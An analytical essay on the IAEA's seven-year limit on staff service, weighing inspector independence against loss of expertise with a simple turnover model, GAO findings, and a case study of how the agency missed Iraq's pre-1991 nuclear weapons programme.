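The limit, though, is a slow and indiscriminate remedy for poor work. A poor inspector can stay for seven years, after which even an excellent one has to leave unless she gets a long-term contract. Those contracts are not always awarded on merit. Zhang and Inomata heard about two equally competent specialists, both needed by the agency and recommended for long-term contracts. Because the share of such contracts was fixed, one stayed and the other left, without a convincing explanation.

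The limit also does not apply to staff on long-term contracts, who have the most time to stop working hard while keeping their jobs. The Director General can decline to renew such a contract when it expires, but to do that fairly he needs the honest appraisals that managers have avoided writing.

Abolishing the limit before improving appraisals would therefore be risky, because the agency would lose its only reliable way to remove weak staff. Rockwood and colleagues would address this risk by making longer service depend on a stricter performance review.

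The limit seems to help less with promotion. Eight of about 55 senior staff left between June 2023 and June 2025. That is around 7 per cent a year, compared with about 11 per cent for regular professionals as a whole, so senior posts opened more slowly than others. A specialist who joins at P4 also has little time to benefit from an opening before her own contract ends, so many openings are likely to help outside candidates more than her.

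The legal reason for the limit is that staff might otherwise acquire a claim to continued employment. This explains the choice of seven years better than any other reason does. But Findlay reports that later rulings of the ILO Administrative Tribunal seemed to set the threshold for such a claim at eight years or more, and that the agency relaxed the rule somewhat. If that reading of the rulings is right, the legal argument would support an eight-year limit about as well as a seven-year one. The agency can also manage long-term employment, since it already offers it to a large minority of its professionals.

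### Independence from whom?

Following the League of Nations' example, the United Nations built a largely permanent civil service to protect its staff from governments, so that officials would not have to fear arbitrary dismissal. The IAEA forbids its staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, but its limit on service means that most of its professionals will need another employer within seven years.

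Suppose an inspector came from her country's national nuclear laboratory and hopes to return there in 18 months. Her team has to decide whether one of her country's allies has adequately explained the presence of particles of highly enriched uranium. She knows who will decide on her next job and can guess which answer they would prefer, so she could feel pressure even if no official calls her.

This pressure can affect a finding only if her government controls jobs in her field, can learn what position she took, and cares about the case. The first condition is often met in the nuclear field, where many employers are state laboratories, regulators and ministries. The second is harder to meet, because safeguards files are confidential and several specialists write each evaluation together. Rockwood and colleagues say that strict rotation can harm inspectors' independence from national interests,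 but they do not describe a case in which it did.

Findlay describes a more direct form of dependence. Some staff who reach the limit stay on short-term contracts funded by their home governments, so their jobs last only as long as those governments keep paying. Senior managers also complained to him that they spent a great deal of time dealing with diplomatic missions that wanted their nationals hired, though lobbying for an appointment is very different from influencing an inspection.

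A guaranteed job at home would reduce an inspector's fear of unemployment. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, required national diplomats who applied for its posts in 2019 to submit a statement from their ministry that mentioned guaranteed reinstatement. Findlay suggests that states could offer their nationals bonuses or promotion after a period at the IAEA. Such promises might attract better candidates, but they would make the inspector's career depend more on the ministry she would return to.

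Long service can also make inspectors less critical. An inspector who has visited the same plant for 12 years knows its managers and relies on their cooperation, so she may accept an explanation that she would have questioned in her first year. A whole department can also develop habits that nobody questions. The usual example is the IAEA's neglect of undeclared activities before 1991, although the agency's rules and member states also contributed to it. Newcomers may notice problems that their colleagues no longer see, but they may not speak up, because a person on a first three-year contract needs a manager's support for an extension.

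The former IAEA official Tariq Rauf argued in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that the Secretariat must look impartial as well as be impartial. He recalled how hard it had been to dispel the perception that an earlier Director General was close to the United States. A government that wants to reject a finding can point to an inspector's last employer and, if the seven-year limit will force her to leave, to her likely next one.

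Inspectors become close to particular people and plants, and moving them between countries would probably address this while losing less expertise than making them leave the agency. An inspector who moves to another region after four or five years leaves those relationships behind but keeps her technical skill and knowledge of agency procedures. Her successor can still ask her about the old files. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, a vacancy notice from 2025, lists Vienna, Tokyo and Toronto as possible work locations, so the agency already has some freedom to move people.

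When the agency reassigns an inspector from one country to another, it still temporarily loses the benefit of her experience with the first country, and she needs the second country's acceptance and often a visa. Rockwood and colleagues report that in 2017 about a quarter of states had few or no designated inspectors, and that visa problems occurred in 10 per cent of the states with safeguards agreements. The agency could limit the disruption by replacing one member of a state evaluation group at a time.

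Internal moves would do less to change habits that the whole department shares, because an inspector would find the same assumptions in her new team. Changing those habits requires hiring outsiders. Retirements alone should open about 40 regular professional posts a year for them, if the agency has the money to fill them.

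## What the agency loses when specialists leave

When an inspector reaches the seven-year limit, the IAEA can usually find another nuclear engineer, but not one who has spent seven years reading the same country's declarations and talking to its officials. The harm therefore depends on how much of her knowledge the inspector acquired at the agency and how long her successor will take to acquire it.

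### Knowledge that is slow to build

An inspector can learn to check a seal or count fuel assemblies fairly quickly, but understanding a country's fuel cycle takes much longer. IAEA officials said they had needed five years to reach the first broader conclusion about Japan and expected Canada to take about as long, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005). An officer who joined the agency when the Japanese evaluation began would have had two years left under the seven-year limit when the evaluation ended.

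Some cases outlast several tours of service. In the early 1990s, inspectors' samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium for longer and in larger amounts than it had declared. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) reports that the agency still could not verify that declaration three decades later. North Korea ended all cooperation in 2009, and in 2017 the agency formed a team to prepare for a possible return. An inspector who joined in 2009 would have reached the seven-year limit in 2016. Anyone on the new team who had inspected North Korean plants for the agency must therefore have had a long-term contract or come back some other way.

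A country's past behaviour can also become relevant long afterwards. In late 2004 the agency found evidence of undeclared nuclear experiments in Egypt from at least 20 years earlier, after reviewing publications by current and former Egyptian nuclear officials. A database can store such publications, but somebody still has to notice that a sentence in an old paper does not fit what the state has declared.

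Inspecting enrichment and reprocessing plants takes a different sort of knowledge, which few people have because few countries run such plants. In a conventional reprocessing plant, the operator dissolves spent fuel in acid and collects the liquid in an accountability tank. The liquid is fairly uniform, so one sample shows what the whole tank contains and can reveal whether someone has changed the process to divert material. Pyroprocessing, a newer method that uses molten salt, has no such tank and its material is uneven, so the agency will need other ways to account for the material. Inspectors often learn about conventional plants by working in one before they join the agency. When one of these inspectors leaves, the agency mainly has to find someone else with that experience, whereas it has to train a new country specialist itself.

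That search can take a long time. The agency took more than two years to fill one post for a senior technician to analyse environmental samples. In 2003 it asked the United States for an expert with rare skills in the same field, but would not take on the candidate because he was 62, the agency's retirement age. The US government instead hired him as a part-time consultant to the agency, which cost the government $56,000 more over two years than paying for him as an expert on loan.

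Judgement in the field may be the slowest skill to develop. Charles Ferguson argued in a 2008 article in Issues in Science and Technology that an inspector can need years to learn how a state might hide weapons work. Some signs of this work, such as tests of conventional high explosives, have nothing to do with counting uranium. The agency has no access to weapon designs and does not want to spread them, so nearly all the weapons experts it can call on come from the five nuclear-weapon states. Much of the judgement also goes into preparation. IAEA officials estimated that each day of complementary access took four days of preparation and analysis at headquarters, compared with two for a routine inspection.

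Some situations are so rare that hardly anyone learns from them directly. In their VCDNP study, Rockwood and colleagues found only one occasion when the agency formally demanded a special inspection of undeclared locations, in North Korea in 1993. They add that this power has atrophied because the agency is reluctant to use it. Under a strict seven-year limit, everyone who had worked on that demand would have left by 2000.

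### How long a newcomer needs

The IAEA's 2025 vacancy notice requires new inspectors to attend six months of structured training, from March to August 2026, before they start their duties. This training fills a sixth of their first three-year contract. They then work in the field under a more experienced colleague until they qualify to inspect alone.

IAEA officials told GAO in interviews in 2004 and 2005 that inspectors, technicians and engineers usually needed one to two years to be fully comfortable and capable in the job. This is the best available figure for time to competence, but it is a managers' estimate that combines very different kinds of work. It is also two decades old, and inspectors' duties were already expanding at the time. The officials were probably describing a competent inspector on ordinary assignments, since otherwise five years' work on Japan would not have been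 necessary.

The entry requirements may have changed since 2005, when the agency wanted six years in the nuclear field and knowledge of enrichment or reprocessing. The 2025 notice asks for five years of relevant experience, "preferably in the nuclear field", and accepts a degree in international relations. The two descriptions may cover different grades. If the agency has relaxed its requirements, it can choose from more candidates, but some of them will have more to learn in Vienna.

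Training newcomers also takes up the time of the most experienced staff. Officials at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which manages US technical support for safeguards, told the auditors that many of the best instructors were leaving through retirement or attrition. Many instructors were also full-time inspectors with growing workloads. A former inspector said that the agency had no good system for assigning mentors to new colleagues, and that some struggled to follow courses taught only in English. High turnover makes these problems worse because more people need training and fewer experienced staff remain to provide it.

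### A simple model of turnover

The model below is an illustration with round numbers and does not describe the actual Department of Safeguards. Suppose that everyone serves T years and needs c years to become competent, and that a post stands empty for v years before the next person arrives. From one arrival to the next takes T + v years, and the post has a competent holder for T − c of them:

share of post-time filled by a competent person = (T − c) / (T + v)

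If a new specialist takes two years to become competent and the post stands vacant for six months after each departure, a seven-year limit means that a competent specialist fills the post for 5 of every 7.5 years, or 67 per cent of the time. With 25-year careers, the figure is 23 of every 25.5 years, or 90 per cent. In both cases, learning accounts for four-fifths of the lost time and vacancies for the rest.

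If every inspector serves T years, about 1/T of them leave each year. The agency had 251 inspectors in 2004, so it would lose about 36 a year if they all served seven years and about 10 a year if they all served 25. If new inspectors take two years to become competent, about 72 of the 251 would be learning at any time under the seven-year limit, or one for every two and a half competent colleagues. With 25-year careers, about 20 would be learning, or one for every eleven or twelve competent colleagues.

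Staff serve for different lengths of time, but the formula still works if T is the average length of service, provided nobody leaves before becoming competent.

| Who stays how long | Average service | Post-time filled by a competent person | Departures a year from 251 inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half leave after 4 years, half after 7 | 5.5 years | 58% | 46 |
| Everyone leaves after 7 years | 7 years | 67% | 36 |
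| 25% of recruits stay 25 years, the rest 7 | 11.5 years | 79% | 22 |
| 45% of recruits stay 25 years, the rest 7 | 15.1 years | 84% | 17 |
| Everyone stays 25 years | 25 years | 90% | 10 |

*Illustration only, with two years to competence and six months' vacancy.*

Early exits do a lot of damage because the agency has already paid for the training and gets fewer useful years in return. Long-term contracts, the main exception to the limit, have a large effect in the other direction. In the model, if a quarter of recruits stay for 25 years, 39 per cent of all staff are eventually past their seventh year. About the same share of the agency's professionals had long-term contracts in 2011. If 45 per cent of recruits stay that long, the share rises to 54 per cent, which was the share of professionals in the Department of Safeguards with long-term contracts in 2011. By this model, the department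 was then closer to a career service than to one with a strict seven-year limit. Any fall in its share of long-term contracts since 2011 has moved it towards 67 per cent.

The results depend heavily on how long a job takes to learn. In a job that takes six months, the figures for seven and 25 years are 87 and 96 per cent. In one that takes five years, as the first evaluation of Japan did, they are 27 and 78 per cent. An average for all inspectors therefore hides most of the harm, which falls on the few jobs that take longest to learn. The results also depend on how much newcomers contribute, which in the model is nothing until they are competent. If they do half the work of a competent colleague while they learn, the original figures for seven and 25 years rise to 80 and 94 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks from 24 percentage points to 14.

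The model also assigns no more value to an inspector in her twentieth year than to one in her third, so it understates the benefit of long experience. But it leaves out everything that supporters of the rotation policy value, such as recent industry practice and the removal of weak staff, and it assumes that skills never go out of date.

### What the GAO found in 2005

A 2005 GAO review warned of a "looming human capital crisis" at the agency. Thirty-eight of the 75 senior inspectors and high-level managers in safeguards were due to retire within five years, including the head of the department and the directors in charge of inspections. Several were experts in enrichment, and they were leaving just as the agency needed more people who could detect secret enrichment plants. US officials thought the losses could harm the quality of the agency's analysis of countries' nuclear programmes.

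Replacing these specialists would be hard. In 2004 the agency judged fewer than 10 per cent of applicants for inspector posts to be well qualified. Fewer people were entering the nuclear field in most countries, and private companies competed for those who did. Some governments had to approve their nationals before the agency could hire them as satellite imagery analysts, and for some analyst posts the agency could not match outside salaries. Hiring took about six months on average, and many new staff arrived after their predecessors had left, with no time for a handover.

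GAO blames the IAEA's personnel problems on compulsory retirement at 62, pressure to cut support staff, and slow hiring. Former IAEA staff described a man who had worked at the agency for 25 years and headed a section in each of its three inspection divisions before he had to retire. The agency classed some equipment technicians and open-source analysts as support staff, so the cuts affected them as well as secretaries. In 2003 the agency had too few staff to test new monitoring systems properly at Chernobyl and at a site in Switzerland.

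The seven-year limit comes up only ten pages after that section, among examples of inefficient spending. IAEA officials say that rotating technical staff every seven years makes many technicians and engineers leave early for careers elsewhere. The agency constantly has to train replacements to run its specialised equipment, and has less time to test and install it. A former head of the unit for unattended monitoring warned that if such equipment failed, the agency might have to verify all the nuclear material in the plant again. The officials could not say how much the turnover cost.

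The best-known evidence of a staffing crisis among inspectors concerns retirement, while the evidence about the limit concerns technicians and engineers. This fits the history of the policy, because in 2005 the agency still exempted inspectors in practice, or none could have reached 25 years' service. The limit has become more important since then. The department grew from 552 staff in 2004 to about 870 in 2022, while the number of inspectors rose only from 251 to about 275. If those counts are comparable, the rest of the department roughly doubled, and it includes the technical staff who were already subject to the limit.

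In a 2008 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Ferguson used the GAO's findings to criticize the agency's personnel rules, although he dated the report to 2006. He complained that the rules make people retire by 62, restrict long-term contracts and require staff "to rotate from job to job every seven years". He is wrong about rotation, and this understates the loss, since staff who only changed jobs would still work at the agency. The GAO report supports him on retirement and, for technical staff, on the seven-year limit, but it does not discuss the restriction on long-term contracts. Ferguson also says that the rules deter some of the best candidates from joining, which is plausible, but he gives no figures.

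The retirement age was easier to change than the seven-year limit. In 2005 it was 60 for people hired before 1990 and 62 for those hired later, in line with the UN pension fund. According to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations, the US State Department and the IAEA convened an international panel in 2006 and 2007, which made more than 100 proposals on staffing. By February 2010 there was a consensus to raise the retirement age, and the agency was working on it. The UN General Assembly later asked organisations in the UN's common system of employment, which includes the IAEA, to raise the age to 65 by 2018.

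A higher retirement age helps the agency somewhat when many people are about to retire at once, but it does little in the long run. In the model, lengthening a career from 25 to 28 years raises the share of post-time filled by competent staff by only one percentage point, while lengthening a seven-year tour of service to ten years raises it by more than nine points, from 67 to 76 per cent.

### Retirement and the limit compared

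A strict seven-year limit would remove more people than the retirements that alarmed the GAO. If a department hires steadily and everyone serves seven years, 5/7 of a typical group, or 71 per cent, will leave within five years. That would be about 54 of the 75 senior people, compared with 38 through retirement. If the model includes the long-term contracts of 2011, the five-year loss falls to about a third.

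The GAO's 51 per cent is also less unusual than it looks, because the 75 people were senior and therefore mostly older. If people typically reach such posts ten years before they retire, half of them will retire in any five-year period. The GAO gives no earlier figure that would show whether the rate had risen, so the number of departures alone does not prove a crisis. The more worrying finding is that the agency had trouble finding good replacements and often started looking too late.

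The agency can foresee both retirements and departures under the seven-year limit, since it knows its employees' ages and contract dates. The limit has the advantage of spreading departures out. If recruitment is steady, one-seventh of the staff leave each year, and most of their colleagues remain to help the newcomers. Retirements can cluster when the agency hired many people of similar age at about the same time.

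This advantage disappears in very small specialities. Suppose the agency has two experts on centrifuge enrichment whose seven-year tours are evenly staggered. If each post stays empty for six months after a departure, one expert leaves every three years and nine months. The other is then the only competent expert for two and a half years: six months while the post is empty and two years while the newcomer learns. The agency therefore depends on one person two-thirds of the time, and has no competent expert if that person resigns or falls ill.

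The agency also loses more experience when an inspector retires than when one leaves after seven years. The man who had run a section in all three inspection divisions could compare how many different states behaved, and losing him was probably worse than losing a typical inspector in her seventh year. But under a strict limit, nobody would have gained his experience. In the model, the average serving inspector has three and a half years' experience with a seven-year limit and twelve and a half with a 25-year career. A wave of retirements is visible because experienced people leave at once, but it is much harder to see the experience that a seven-year limit prevents staff from gaining.

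### Budgets, vacancies and the missing measurement

*Identifying the Right Skills and Expertise* (Goldschmidt, 2010) still described an "incipient crisis in staffing" just as the GAO's five years were ending. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former Deputy Director General of the agency, was most worried about highly technical specialities in which private companies also recruit, and he wanted the IAEA to reconsider both the rotation policy and its salaries. Pay and the limit probably reinforce each other. A centrifuge engineer might accept a lower salary for a secure career, or a short contract for a high salary, but the agency often offers neither the security nor the high salary. It is therefore difficult to say how many people it loses because of the limit alone.

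The GAO no longer discussed turnover in its 2024 report, nor did it discuss the seven-year limit or vacancies. For that review, it asked IAEA officials and 29 other people, including officials from member states and US laboratories, what could impair safeguards. They named tight budgets, the growth of nuclear power, new types of plant, wars and disasters, and uncooperative states. The omissions are modest evidence that the limit is not among the agency's most urgent problems, but only weak evidence that it is harmless, since people who have worked with a rule for years may no longer think to mention it.

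The IAEA pays inspectors only from its regular budget, which limits how many it can employ. That budget has had almost no real growth since the 1980s apart from occasional increases. By October 2022, inflation had cut its purchasing power by 11 per cent in 15 months. The agency estimated that it needed a price adjustment of 9.9 per cent for 2023, but member states approved 4.9 per cent. Governments can pay for other safeguards specialists, and in 2022 they funded 35 experts and 24 junior professional officers. But a junior officer usually stays for two years, about as long as a newcomer may need to become fully capable.

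The agency therefore cannot easily hire more inspectors to make up for inexperience. A new Japanese plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium is expected to need eight or nine more inspectors in a division of about 80. For comparison, in the model, keeping a quarter of recruits for 25 years instead of making everyone leave after seven would put competent inspectors in about 34 more of 275 posts at any time. The real gain would be smaller, because many staff already stay longer than seven years and newcomers do some useful work.

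Tight budgets also make each departure more damaging. About 125 regular professionals a year left the agency between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and 199 posts were vacant at the end of that period. At that rate, a post stays empty for roughly a year and a half, three times as long as assumed in the model. With an 18-month vacancy, the competent share falls from 67 to 59 per cent under a seven-year limit, but only from 90 to 87 per cent with 25-year careers. The limit also creates more vacancies that the agency can leave unfilled. The departure and vacancy figures cover all departments, so vacancies may be shorter in safeguards. Hiring there still seems slow, since the inspector notice closed in June 2025 and the training course began nine months later.

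No published study measures the seven-year limit's effect on the detection of undeclared activities. In 2005 GAO found that the IAEA had no system for measuring how well it detected such activities. The agency's indicators counted things like completed inspections and declared material accounted for. The State Department replied that the problem could not be fully solved because undeclared activities are hard to detect. By February 2010, according to GAO's follow-up, nobody had developed a dedicated measure.

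Too few undeclared nuclear programmes have been discovered to show whether the limit has weakened detection, and the agency cannot count the programmes it has missed. Comparing its record before and after the limit began to apply to inspectors would not settle the question either, because satellite imagery, environmental sampling and the number of Additional Protocols in force all changed over the same years. The agency could do a narrower study of whether state evaluation groups with many newcomers take longer to resolve inconsistencies, or whether reviewers find more mistakes in those groups' reports. It already has the staffing records and reviews it would need.

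## Iraq before 1991 and the part that staffing played

Iraq ran the largest secret weapons programme that the IAEA is known to have missed, while inspectors were visiting the country twice a year. The case often comes up in arguments about the agency's staff. The seven-year limit cannot explain the failure, because in practice the agency still exempted inspectors from it. But staffing could have contributed in other ways. Inspectors may have stayed so long that they no longer questioned old habits, or may not have known what a secret enrichment plant looks like.

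### What inspectors saw and what Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards a few years later. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor under construction at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad. Kay (1993), who led three of the IAEA's inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, said in a lecture that the Iraqi government then debated leaving the treaty. Saddam Hussein asked Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who later became the programme's scientific head, whether staying in would hinder secret weapons work. By his own account, Jaffar answered at once that it would have no effect.

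He had judged the inspections correctly. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building, which together occupied little more than a quarter of Tuwaitha. Demetrius Perricos, a safeguards official who led the first inspection after the war, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by PNNL, that Iraqi escorts took inspectors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, which Iraq had built to protect against air attack, hid the rest.

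Iraq did most of the development work for its weapons programme behind those banks. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, describes four enrichment methods that Iraq tried: gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, chemical separation and electromagnetic separation. Iraq put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses machines called calutrons. A calutron's magnets bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve into its own collector. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned them once it had a better process.

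Iraq was building two calutron plants. Dillon and Baute estimate that together they would have produced about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium, enough for one bomb, and over three times as much from uranium already enriched to 4 per cent. The centrifuge work was less advanced. Iraq had run one machine successfully, and by their figures it would have taken a century to make a kilogram of weapons-usable uranium. But Kay says Iraq had bought or made enough parts for at least 10,000 centrifuges. If all had worked as well as the first, they could have produced about 100 kilograms a year.

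Dillon and Baute put the programme's cost at well over three billion dollars, and Kay put it at seven to twelve billion. Kay told the US Senate in October 1991 that the programme had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq also held nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some from its own phosphate ore.

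After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. The fuel was under IAEA safeguards, so routine inspections should have revealed its loss, but they were about six months apart and might have revealed it too late. After the war, inspectors found the fuel apparently intact.

### How the programme came to light

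UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the ceasefire terms and gave inspectors access to any site, person or document in Iraq. On 15 April, Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, set up an Action Team to carry out the inspections. Its first mission arrived in mid-May with 35 people, including safeguards inspectors, bomb disposal experts, and enrichment and weapons specialists on loan from governments.

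The mission soon located the reactor fuel, some of which Iraq had buried on farmland, but it found no proof of a secret programme. The Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha and seemed to have wrecked some of them further. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a surprisingly large electricity supply. Even so, Perricos recalls that they came back describing it as a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose.

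They also brought back photographs. In Vienna a veteran of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, sorted them into two piles, one showing a large hall with high ceilings and the other a smaller hall. He said Iraq had planned to enrich uranium to 5 per cent in the large hall and enrich it further in the smaller one. He recognised the layout from Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the United States had run its own calutrons.

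The other clue came from American satellite images. As the first mission was leaving, a photo interpreter saw Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. He recognized the shapes because he happened to have studied pictures of another bombed site during the war, according to Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). The discs were calutron magnets. On the second mission, in June, Kay's team at first told the Iraqis a day ahead where it wanted to go, as the agency normally did, and the Iraqis moved the magnets or refused access.

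The team then arrived unannounced at a military camp. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July Iraq declared its calutron, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work. In September inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that described work on a bomb, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for days because they refused to return the documents.

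Iraq concealed the site of its centrifuge project, at Rashdiya on the northern edge of Baghdad, for another four years. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the minister who had supervised the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and the Iraqi government hurried to disclose what he might reveal.

| Site | Purpose | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, undeclared buildings | Most enrichment research; separation of a few grams of plutonium | Inspections and Iraqi declarations, summer 1991 |
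| Al Qaim | Uranium from phosphate ore | Inspections and Iraqi declarations, summer 1991 |
| Al Jesira | Uranium compounds for enrichment | Inspections and Iraqi declarations, summer 1991 |
| Tarmiya | First calutron plant, partly equipped | Photographs from May 1991, then Iraq's July declaration |
| Al Sharqat | Second calutron plant, unfinished | Third inspection, July 1991 |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge manufacture | Fourth inspection, July and August 1991 |
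| Al Atheer | Weapon development and production | Role confirmed by documents from the sixth inspection, September 1991 |
| Rashdiya | Centrifuge development | Iraqi disclosures, August 1995 |

*Sources: Thorne; Dillon and Baute.*

### Why the agency missed it

The agency had more legal authority than it used. Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not. When governments negotiated the model for such agreements in the early 1970s, South Africa proposed limiting safeguards to declared material. The proposal failed because a state could cheat by leaving material out of its declaration, as Findlay recounts in Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022). The agency could also request special inspections. But routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared plants, and in practice the agency did not inspect beyond them.

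Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the Department of Safeguards, recalled that the 1970 negotiations had left something close to a taboo on looking for secret activities, and that the agency designed its inspections accordingly. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) quotes him and traces how the taboo became an assumption. When the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the agency in 1985, she was surprised to find that even its legal office thought safeguards concerned only declared material.

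This narrow focus had a technical rationale. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, explains in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's work that the agency expected any secret plant to run on material taken from declared ones, so careful accounting at the declared plants would reveal it. Iraq's calutron programme escaped this check because it used uranium that had never entered the accounts.

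Inspectors also had little independent information. The agency did not let them use press reports when assessing compliance, and governments were reluctant to share intelligence. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the Action Team, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the United States knew about uranium production at Al Qaim while the IAEA did not, and that Western intelligence services had followed Iraq's centrifuge project for years. European newspapers discussed the project too. Dillon and Baute think press reports from the late 1980s should have been enough to arouse suspicion.

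Shared intelligence would not have exposed everything, however. According to Kay, American photo interpreters had judged that Tarmiya was not a major nuclear site because they saw no security fence, air defences or power supply. Iraq had brought in 150 megawatts through 25 kilometres of underground cable, and the site needed no fence because it lay inside a large military exclusion zone.

Deference to governments made it harder to act on doubts. Some safeguards staff suspected that if they found a violation, member states or the agency's own leaders would press them to ignore it or keep it quiet for as long as possible. Governments also influenced who inspected them, because a state can object to individual inspectors. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in the early 1980s, reported that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had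 inspected Iraq since 1976. This was a narrow group to rely on, although that does not prove the inspectors were lax.

*Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (Findlay 2022), the main study of the failure, has one chapter on political and organisational explanations and a longer one on culture. In his 2021 paper, which draws on the book, Findlay presents the culture as largely a product of politics and organisation. States had second thoughts about the intrusive system they had agreed to. The agency had a growing number of declared plants to inspect on a tight budget, and its engineers were more comfortable measuring real material than speculating about hidden material. Over the years the narrow focus came to seem natural. Findlay calls this drift "over-determined" because many causes pushed in the same direction.

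Given that weighting, changing any single cause, including staffing, would probably not have been enough. Culture is also the hardest cause to test. Rich Hooper, who worked on strengthening safeguards after Iraq, spent a couple of weeks with a veteran of the agency in 1993 trying to find out why it had concentrated on declared material. He concluded that there was no answer. If the people involved cannot explain how the habit arose, "culture" may partly be a label for whatever politics and budgets do not explain.

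Dillon and Baute blame a basic weakness in the safeguards system and defend how the Secretariat applied it. Each led the Action Team, so they had some interest in defending the agency, and the Secretariat's reluctance helped special inspections fall into disuse. But an inspector who followed the procedures perfectly would still not have gone to Tarmiya.

### Did inspectors stay too long?

Long service could have helped the habit last. By 1991 the agency's safeguards culture was more than three decades old, and inspectors who had absorbed it early could stay and pass it on. There is little evidence for this. Findlay lists the rotation policy among the influences on the agency's culture today and recommends a staff survey that would cover the policy's effects, but he does not show that long-serving inspectors in the 1980s were less suspicious than new ones.

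The timing also counts against the idea. Rometsch's taboo dates from 1970, when NPT safeguards were new and nobody had spent a career applying them. Turnover may even have made matters worse. In Findlay's account, the assumption grew stronger as memories of the negotiations faded and new staff took it for granted that their job was to look for diversion of declared material. A colleague who remembered the defeat of South Africa's proposal could have corrected them. But experience might not have helped, since Rometsch was in charge of safeguards at the time and remembered a taboo.

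Newcomers and outsiders sometimes noticed the gap, as Rockwood had. After a week with the agency's safeguards advisory group, Roger Howsley of British Nuclear Fuels told his boss he did not understand why inspectors verified only declared material, since nobody would divert that. His boss replied that he would understand eventually. A strict limit on service would have brought in more people who might ask Howsley's question, but they would probably have received the same answer until the war discredited it.

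Among the possible staffing causes, recruitment and training are more convincing than length of service. Findlay writes that member states essentially nominated the inspectors, and that the agency did not choose them for investigative skill. In the early years it gave them little training and filed their reports carelessly. The agency could have corrected all of this without changing how long anyone stayed.

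### What the outside specialists added

According to Kelley, the IAEA had no centrifuge experts on its staff and only a small part of the weapons expertise it needed. After the war it borrowed experts in both fields. The most important centrifuge inspectors came from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco, and others came from the US Department of Energy. They had followed Iraq's purchases for several years and looked for particular machines by serial number. Arabic speakers decided which documents to seize. An American dam engineer checked rumours of nuclear construction at a dam near Mosul, and French military divers searched the Tigris for the water intake of an alleged underground reactor. Neither search found anything, which helped to rule out both suspicions.

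Recent experience was sometimes a handicap. At Al Atheer, an inspector of about 35 from an American weapons laboratory told Kay that the site could not be for weapons work because its rooms would not meet current US workplace safety standards. Other scientists rejected a weapons test bunker because it seemed to collect too little data. Modern designers found Iraq's computer codes primitive, but people who had worked on the early American and British bombs judged them much better than the codes of their own day. Iraq was repeating work from the 1940s and 1950s, so people who remembered that period understood the program best.

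The identification of Tarmiya is an argument for very long experience, but only a weak one for long contracts at the IAEA. The man who recognised the site had learned about calutrons at Oak Ridge in the 1940s, and the agency needed him only when it had photographs to show him. Nobody would have kept a calutron specialist on staff for decades in case a state revived an abandoned method.

If the agency had sent him to Tuwaitha in 1988 as an ordinary inspector, he would have seen two reactors, a small laboratory and a store, none of which contained a calutron. If he had asked what was behind the earth banks, his escorts could have refused to show him. He would have had no reason to visit Tarmiya, 60 kilometres north of Baghdad, and no right to go there on a routine inspection. At best, he might have persuaded the Director General to ask for a special inspection, which the agency considered politically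 impossible.

The post-war inspections provide a rough check on this reasoning. In May 1991 the agency had far wider access and sent specialists, but they returned without proof. Finding the magnets took the right veteran to interpret the photographs and satellite images. Even the strongest inspection team the agency had ever assembled did not establish where Iraq had based its centrifuge project until the Iraqis disclosed it in 1995. Better staff clearly helped once they could go to the right places, but under the rules of the 1980s they would probably have found little.

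Changing the rules while keeping the same inspectors would probably have achieved more. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) argues that with the powers of the later Additional Protocol, inspectors would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere, as it did with its centrifuges, but that would have made the programme slower and more expensive.

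### From accounts to whole countries

The IAEA began its main reform, Programme 93+2, in 1993 and planned to complete it in two years, hence the name. Under the programme, the agency used some powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites, and proposed others that needed states' consent. This led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Rockwood and colleagues describe how, since the early 2000s, the agency has combined the protocol with the older agreements in an approach designed for each state as a whole.

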